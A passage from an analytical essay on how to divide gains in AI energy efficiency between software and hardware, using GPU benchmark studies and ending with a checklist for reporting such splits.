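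Chen and colleagues also report that AI systems in actual use often run at only 5–20% of their capacity. New chips frequently arrive before programmers finish tuning software for the previous ones. At full capacity, the same machines could in principle do 5 to 20 times as much work. The energy saving could be smaller, because an idle chip uses less power than a busy one.

Low utilisation doesn't clearly belong to either the algorithm or the hardware. A chip may be idle because its program is badly tuned, because its memory is slow, or because few people are using it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that going from 1 request to 64 at a time on a single H100 cut the energy per token 43- to 47-fold, with the same models and chip. By comparison, a model with 32 billion weights used only about three times as much energy per token as one with 8 billion. Anyone splitting the gap into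 just two factors would have to assign the whole effect of load to one of them.

### Ranges and families of machines

When engineers can test every combination of two changes, they can report the effect of each change both when it is made first and when it is made second. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* did so for number format and clock speed on the A100.

| Kilojoules for the same prompts | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
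|---|---|---|
| **Normal clock speed** | 1,883 | 1,086 |
| **Reduced clock speed** | 1,340 | 726 |

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts energy by a factor of 1.73 at normal clock speed and 1.84 at reduced speed. Reducing the clock speed cuts it by a factor of 1.41 with 16-bit numbers and 1.49 with 8-bit numbers. Applying the factors of 1.73 and 1.41 to the top-left cell (16-bit, normal speed) predicts 772 kilojoules for both changes together, 6% above the measured 726. In this case, it is accurate to say that lower precision saves a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 and lower clock speed a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

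The ranges are narrow partly because the chip never changed. They are usually wider between chips, but can still be useful within one chip family. *Characterizing Energy Consumption in Large Language Models through Design Space Exploration* (2026) tested four models on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Replacing 8-bit weights with 4-bit ones raised the median speed by a factor of 1.37 on the V100, 1.26 on the A100 and 1.16 on the H100. These figures are for speed rather than energy, but they show a software gain on all three chips that is smaller on the newer ones.

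Some programs can't move even between chips in the same family. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) found that an 8-bit method called EETQ was among the most efficient on NVIDIA's A6000, but its software didn't yet support the H100.

For brains and transformers, the ranges cover many orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether moving a transformer from neurons to silicon would use less energy or more. Reporting the range makes clear that the split can't yet guide a decision, which a single Shapley average would hide.

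A split within one family may still be unreliable if both factors changed at once. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that run on personal computers and workstations. It compared a 2023 model on a 2018-era graphics card with a 2025 model on Apple's M4 Max. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, which the paper divides into factors of 3.1 for the model and 1.7 for the hardware.

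The factor of 3.1 is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% to 71.3%, so this split attributes the entire fall in power to the hardware. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that a model's power use depends on how many weights it uses per token. Testing the new model on the old card would help, but the model needs about 60 gigabytes even with 4-bit weights, and the card has 24.

The split also changes with the unit. For accuracy per joule, which takes speed into account, they report an 18-fold gain over 16 months, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share rises from about a third to about three fifths. Their comparison of the same models on two current chips is much stronger evidence about hardware. NVIDIA's B200 gave 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max, and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule.

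### When a rough split is good enough

Forecasters can fairly object that they need some estimate of the split. A government considering limits on chips has to guess how much AI would improve without new ones, and a research funder has to divide money between software and hardware. If they refuse to estimate a split, their decisions will still depend on one that nobody else can examine or criticise, so a rough explicit estimate may be better.

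This defence works when every value in the plausible range would lead to the same decision. If a software project would cut energy use by a factor of 2 to 4, and a hardware project with the same budget by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, the funder can choose software without knowing either figure precisely. A rough estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is also good enough for Davidson and Houlden's forecast of the first year of a software intelligence explosion, because the forecast barely depends on it. It is not good enough for estimating how far progress could eventually go.

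A rough split is also reasonable under conditions close to those in which it was measured. *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025) tested how well measurements carry over to other conditions by training a program to predict how many requests a GPU could handle before responses became too slow. The average error was about 15% in the best test on H100s alone, but 73% when the program learned mainly from H100s and had to predict results for a new workload on A100s. *EnergyLens* (2026) had more success with a formula for energy use that worked across several kinds of GPU, but only after its developers refitted twelve numbers using new measurements. If even predictions between two NVIDIA GPUs need new data, a split between neurons and silicon made without crossed measurements deserves little trust.

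Forecasters can often avoid the split. They can predict the energy used per prompt by extending the overall trend, as long as algorithms and chips keep improving together. They need a split if one of the two might stop improving, for example because of limits on chip production. The best evidence would then come from running new programs on old chips, as in the experiment with SAT solvers, rather than from comparing data centres with brains.

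Anyone who publishes a split should state:

- the task, such as cleaning up one live stream of speech rather than 256 recordings at once;
- the performance level that both systems reach, preferably measured on completed work;
- the system boundary, including whether idle power, cooling and training count;
- the level of description, meaning how much detail a program must share with the original to count as the same algorithm, and whether features such as sparsity count as algorithm or hardware;
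- the order of the changes, with a range if the order matters, or a note that both changed together;
- the reference point, meaning the model, chip, software and load that the comparison starts from.
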